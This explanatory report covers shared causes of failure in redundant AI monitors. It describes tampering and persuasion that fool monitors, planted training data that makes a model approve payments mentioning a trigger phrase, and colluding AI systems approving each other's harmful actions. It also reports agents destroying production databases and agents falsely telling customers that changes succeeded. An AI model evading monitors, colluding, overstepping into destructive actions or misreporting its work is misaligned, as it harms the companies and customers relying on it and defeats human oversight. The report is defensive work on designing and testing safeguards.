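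When Zanolini recalculated the condition on random resamples of the data, it held in 75% of them, just short of the 80% he had required. He reports this as a failure of the worst-case claim, as the study plan had specified.

The plan also included a second pool, which added a rule-based program that reads the vendor record as a thirteenth monitor. The program still approved under the text that had left only two readers of the invoice, so the payment had a second source. The condition then held in every resample. In this pool, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. The program's approval can be decisive under the two-source rule, but in a vote it is only one of thirteen.

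Persuasive text has no effect on the program, but a forged vendor record does. If there are only two programs, an intruder who forges one record and persuades every model to block the same payment would leave at most one program approving it. Zanolini calculates that a company needs three such programs on three independent records to keep correct payments going in that case. More generally, it needs 2*b* + 1 programs to withstand *b* forged records, much like the condition for recovering the state from corrupted sensors. The programs could do the whole job without language models if all the records were tables with matching fields, but invoices and web pages often have to be read first, and messages or contract clauses have no fields to compare.

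The study covers one task with fictional data, and its sources were independent by design. Zanolini also improved the monitors' instructions before the tampering began, because the first version caused errors on ordinary payments. The new instructions told the monitors to compare each field, which may partly explain why text in the justification did not lead them to approve frauds. In other tasks, persuasion might produce wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, and these errors would then spread from one source to another.

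### Shared training data

False text can also reach models through their training data. Developers train on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the public web, so several models may learn from false or manipulative material that someone plants there. This route is slower than forging a document, because the material has to get past the developers' filters and affects only models trained afterwards. It is also harder to undo, because correcting the planted text does not change a model that has already learned from it.

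Zanolini cites evidence about related problems. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2025) showed that text planted in a document collection can mislead several models that look up answers there. Manipulative text often works on more than one model, which Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) linked to similarities in how models represent information internally. Neither result measures how often planted training data makes different companies' models fail together, but they suggest that a shared collection of text and similar internal representations can each be a shared cause of failure.

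Planted training data would undermine the two-source rule in particular. Suppose one model has learned to approve any payment that mentions a certain phrase. The three monitors that run on that model read three different sources, so their approvals satisfy the rule even if every other monitor objects. Zanolini's study included a stricter rule that withstands the loss of one model family and one source together. It approved no frauds in the second run but blocked 20.6% of correct payments. Even that rule fails if the planted data has affected all the model families.

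### Is redundancy any use against an intelligent adversary?

Critics of redundancy in AI safety argue that it protects against bad luck more than against deliberate attacks. If two monitors' misses are unrelated, only one fraud in 10,000 may get past both. That average is reassuring if frauds arrive at random, but a fraudster who can try different versions and see which ones succeed will search for one that gets past both monitors and use it repeatedly.

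Stored files have the same problem. A checksum is a number calculated from a file's contents, and it reveals almost any accidental change. But someone who alters the file deliberately can calculate a new checksum to match. Detecting that kind of change requires a digital signature, which depends on a secret key.

The objection is stronger if the adversary is the AI system itself. Several models with the same goal might approve each other's harmful actions without exchanging messages, because each can predict what the others would do. Giving them different documents would not help, since none of them is mistaken about the evidence. In Zanolini's framework, they would count as one group that can fail together, and safety would depend on the monitors outside it.

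Zanolini's results support part of the objection. He examined an intruder who knows the rule in use and picks the most damaging of the 84 kinds of tampering in the second run. In this worst case, a simple majority blocked all correct payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, compared with 7.4% on average, and the two-source rule blocked 10%. None of the three rules approved any frauds in this test.

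The reply to the objection is that redundancy can limit what a single act of tampering reaches, without relying on luck. A forged invoice can fool only the monitors that read invoices, however clever the forger is. An intruder without the secret key can't authenticate a false reading, however many times they try. A designer who reasons this way lists what each kind of access would let an intruder corrupt, then chooses a rule that still works if an intruder uses any one of them, rather than multiplying failure rates.

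That argument depends on the list being complete. When Zanolini tried 18 of the pilot's texts on new payments, one persuaded a group of monitors that was not on the list from the second run. The two-source rule would still have worked, because the three monitors that still approved had read three different sources, but the list had not guaranteed this.

The list can also be wrong about which sources are separate. If a company's accounting system copies bank details from the supplier's portal every night, a false account number entered in the portal will be in the vendor record by morning. The false number will then satisfy the two-source rule, although the intruder had to alter only one record.

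## How can a designer find and reduce shared causes?

A designer can find shared causes by listing everything each channel's answer depends on, marking what several channels have in common, and deliberately breaking each shared item in a test. Safety engineers call the listing *common-cause analysis*. In a process plant, it might show that two backup pumps take power from the same cable. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar.

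For AI monitors, the procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the harmful action that the monitors should stop.
2. For each monitor, list its inputs, definitions, model family, training data, prompt, host computer and the people who can change it.
3. Trace each item back to where it came from, and mark every ancestor that two or more monitors share.
4. Put a fault into each ancestor and record which monitors still object.
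5. Change the design and repeat the tests.

The tracing often has to go back more than one step, as with the vendor record that copies the supplier's portal every night.

### An agent that changes a database

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported that another agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. At that speed, monitors have to check a command before it runs.

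Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old accounts from a test copy of the production database. Three monitors check each destructive command, and any one of them can block it.

- The summary reviewer is a language model from the same family as the agent. It reads the agent's summary of what the command will do.
- The command reviewer is a model from another company. It reads the command itself.
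- The rule checker is a short program. It blocks the command unless a configuration file labels the target database "test".

Both reviewers also see that label. The designer tests the monitors on a stand-in for the production database. In every test, the agent tries to delete real accounts, so every monitor should object. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Ancestor | Monitors that depend on it | Fault injected | Who still objects |
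|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | All three | It labels the production database "test" | Nobody |
| List of destructive commands | All three | It omits TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table | Nobody |
| Host computer | All three | It stops responding, and the software counts a missing verdict as approval | Nobody |
| Administrator's account | All three | An intruder uses it to switch the monitors off | Nobody |
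| Reviewers' prompt | Both reviewers | It no longer tells them to check the target | Rule checker |
| Public training text | Both reviewers | The command is one that many web pages wrongly call reversible | Rule checker |
| Agent's model family | Summary reviewer | The summary contains text that this family tends to obey | Command reviewer and rule checker |
| Agent's summary | Summary reviewer | It names the wrong database | Command reviewer and rule checker |

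The monitors use two model families and two methods, yet four of the eight faults trigger none of them. Adding a model from a third company would not change any of those four results.

Each of the four shared causes needs its own repair. The rule checker can ask the target database whether customers have logged in during the past hour, which would reveal a wrong label. The company can replace the list of destructive commands with a list of harmless ones and send everything else to the monitors, so that a forgotten command causes a false alarm instead of a miss. Leaving unlisted status codes undecided would have prevented the error in the satellite counts in a similar way. The software can treat a missing verdict as a refusal, and the company can require two people to switch off the monitors.

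The company could also give the agent a password that works only on the test database. A command sent to the production database would then fail even if every monitor approved it.

Repairs can introduce new shared causes. If the rule checker looks up the database's address in the same configuration file and that address is wrong, the checker could query the test database while the agent's command goes to the production one. The checker should therefore use the agent's actual connection.

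Some shared ancestors are too expensive to remove. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The templates list *defeaters*, or reasons to doubt the argument. One is that a sensor and the guard that checks it may both rely on GPS, or may both perform poorly in the same situations. A designer can give the guard a different type of input or a different computer, or accept the dependence and claim less confidence in the system.

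### Running the tests

Testers can inject faults without changing the agent or the monitors. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this by placing small programs between an agent and its tools, model calls and guardrail checks to alter what passes through. These programs record the faults in a separate log, so testers know what happened even if the agent's log is wrong. The tests also need a safe place to run. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) injects faults only around an isolated application that the researchers own, and does not affect customers' data or the companies that supply the models.

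A monitor may miss a fault because it never received the relevant evidence or because it misjudged that evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) separates these cases by inspecting the content each monitor received. Using a more capable model can fix errors of judgement, but it cannot make up for evidence the monitor never received.

Evidence can also be available without anyone looking at it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on a simulated airline booking system. When an agent tried to change a reservation, the system reported success but left it unchanged. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again.

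In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those runs. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 and never saw it in 57. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30.

He and colleagues then removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Runs in which the evidence arrived in time fell from 54 out of 115 to zero, and every agent relied on the false report. In the database case, the company should therefore program the software around the monitors to read the database, rather than leave that decision to a model.

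Fault injection covers only the faults that testers think of, and a simulation can hide others. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a simulator and in a small test room, and two problems appeared only in the test room. The cart's image recognition often identified a panel with a printed car on it as a bed, and the laser distance sensor, part of the cart's safety monitor, failed to detect some obstacles in the camera's blind spot.

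The tests also go out of date when a model changes. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks, which raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But in 784 of the 170,603 test cases, the retrained network was wrong where the original had been right. If another channel also misses some of those cases, the update creates new joint failures. A designer should therefore repeat the tests after every update.

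### Judging shared failures without measurements

Designers sometimes have to choose safeguards before anyone can test them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) tried to reason out which alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as people intend) would fail together.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
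- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings instead.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- Debate has two models argue in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
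- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results.

They judged each technique against seven conditions. In the table, × means the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, and a question mark means the answer is unclear.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
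|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | | | | ? | | × | × |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | × | × | × | × | | ? | |
| Models learn early to feign good behaviour | × | × | × | | × | | |
| AI systems collude | | × | × | × | | ? | |
| Training on a narrow harmful task spoils behaviour in general | × | × | × | × | | | |
| Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it | × | × | × | × | | | |
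| Good behaviour does not carry over to new situations | × | × | × | × | × | | × |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap and easy to combine, but the same five conditions can make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only condition that threatens both is the last one, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

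These judgements are fragile. In the table, iterated amplification has no mark for feigned good behaviour or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Adding those two marks would raise its total from two to four, and it would no longer look like one of the safest techniques.

The share of marks that techniques have in common also can't be used to estimate how often they would fail together. A mark doesn't show how likely a failure is, so two techniques that each fail 1% of the time under some condition get the same marks as two that each fail 90% of the time. And Dung and Mai deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques, leaving out weaknesses peculiar to one.

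Even specific predictions about shared failures can be wrong, as Zanolini found with payment monitors from the same model family. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of conditions to test than as a guide to how much protection a combination provides.

### A second channel that may be perfect

For one kind of design, a designer can limit the chance of a joint failure without measuring how failures overlap. Littlewood and Rushby consider designs like the two protection systems at Sizewell B, with a complex channel A and a channel B so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail dangerously on any input. If either channel can stop a harmful action, the system fails only when both channels fail. That cannot happen if B is perfect, so

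P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Multiplying is valid here because whether B contains a fault, unlike whether A fails, does not depend on the input.

One misreading of the requirements could still make both estimates too low, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the chance of a cause common to both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

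UK nuclear regulators recommend claiming no less than one in 100,000 for *C*. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the limit is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or two in 100,000. Cutting B's chance of imperfection from 1% to 0.01% would lower the limit only to about one in 100,000, because *C* would not change.

In the database case, suppose the command reviewer misses one harmful command in 100 and the rule checker has a 1% chance of containing a fault. Multiplying these gives an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance that both miss a harmful command. But if the configuration file is wrong for one harmful command in 1,000, the limit rises to 11 in 10,000. Correcting the file's labels would then lower the limit far more than improving either monitor.

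Assessors are rarely certain of a channel's failure rate or its chance of imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby cite a result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that channel B's chance of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. Assessors have to account for any common cause in those doubts.

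To support a claim that B is probably perfect, its designers should make B do very little and write a precise rule that covers every dangerous failure. A computer-checked proof can then show that the program follows the rule, and tests should find no failures. A single test failure disproves the claim, and the designers must then replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for the chance that such a channel is imperfect.

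A language model can't easily meet this standard. Nobody can write a complete formal rule for "this deletion is what the company wants", so nobody can prove that the model follows one. Its verdict depends on billions of weights, and extensive testing will usually turn up at least one wrong approval. The chance of imperfection is then 100%, so the limit on joint failures is no better than A's own failure rate. The model may still catch many of A's errors, but its designer has to measure how often the two fail together. Where developers cannot fully verify an AI guard, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing that it is reliable instead of claiming that it is correct.

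A rule-based checker has a better chance of being proven correct. A rule such as "Block every command that changes data on the production server" takes a few lines of code, and a designer can check every kind of command against it. But this proves only that the checker enforces that rule. It would not flag an agent deleting the wrong accounts from the test database.

### The cost of the second channel's false alarms

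If either channel can block an action alone, the second channel adds its own false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 database changes a year, of which 20 are harmful, and each harmful change that gets through costs $50,000. A reviewer that misses 5% of the harmful changes lets one through each year, so a second channel can save at most about $50,000 a year. If the second channel wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate changes, and each delay costs $20, its false alarms cost about $40,000 a year. At 3% they cost about $60,000, and the company would be better off without the second channel.

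Some false alarms are dangerous in themselves. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their cockpit displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor's design assumed that such rates were impossible and classified them as a sign of a faulty data connection, which triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the reset.

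Suppressing false alarms can create a shared cause. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used the one it rated as healthier, but a fault stopped that computer from sending commands. A separate device could have warned the pilots, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The independent warning therefore depended on the health of the computers it was supposed to check.

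Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is spread among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

### What each remedy removes

The best remedy depends on which shared cause the tests have exposed.

| Remedy | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company | Faults in one company's weights or training | Common training text, prompts and documents |
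| Separate evidence for each monitor | A forged or mistaken record | A misunderstanding of how to read the records |
| A different method, such as a rule-based program | The effect of persuasive text, and mistakes common to language models | Wrong records and wrong rules |
| A check against outside reality | Wrong labels and false reports of success | Harm that appears only later, and measurements of the wrong thing |
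| Human review | Mistakes that models make and people do not | Anything that misleads people and models alike |

Using another model is often the easiest change, but it does little to remove shared causes if both models read the same documents. The gain can be much larger for conventional software. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that adding a second, different program makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average, though not as rare as they would be if the two programs failed independently.

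Better evidence may not help unless the monitor also has a method for using it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) studied problems that only a comparison of two runs can reveal, such as whether a service leaked another customer's data. Models told to imagine the second run did no better than chance. They needed both the results of a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. Models given the true stored value but no procedure reached only 68.2%, and one scored 49%.

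In the database example, the software could run the command on a copy, list the accounts that disappear, and block the command if any of them belongs to a customer who has logged in recently. This combines outside evidence with a fixed rule. It would catch such a deletion even if a misleading summary, a persuasive note or a mistake learned from the web had misled both reviewers. It would not catch a wrong definition of an old account, such as one that ignores customers who use the service without logging in.

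### When people share the machine's blind spot

People can catch errors that models have in common, and models can catch hazards that a tired person misses, as in Radpour's laboratory example.

Having a person check commands as well as a model can help much less if both read the same summary. Suppose a model misses 8% of harmful commands: 6% because the agent's summary hides the harm, and 2% for other reasons. A person who inspects the database directly misses 10%, independently of the model, so together they miss 0.8%. An equally careful person who reads only the summary misses all of the 6% and a tenth of the 2%, so together they miss 6.2%.

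Reviewers can share other causes of error with the monitors. The "test" label on their screen may come from the same configuration file, or their training may be based on the same mistaken policy. A reviewer who sees three approvals before looking at the command may defer to them. The company can reduce these risks by giving reviewers their own connection to the database and having them record a decision before they see the monitors' verdicts.

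A designer can test human reviewers the same way as the other monitors, by mixing a few harmful commands, aimed at a stand-in database, into their ordinary work. If the reviewers approve these commands whenever the configuration file is wrong, they provide no protection against that fault, and adding more reviewers who see the same screen will not help.
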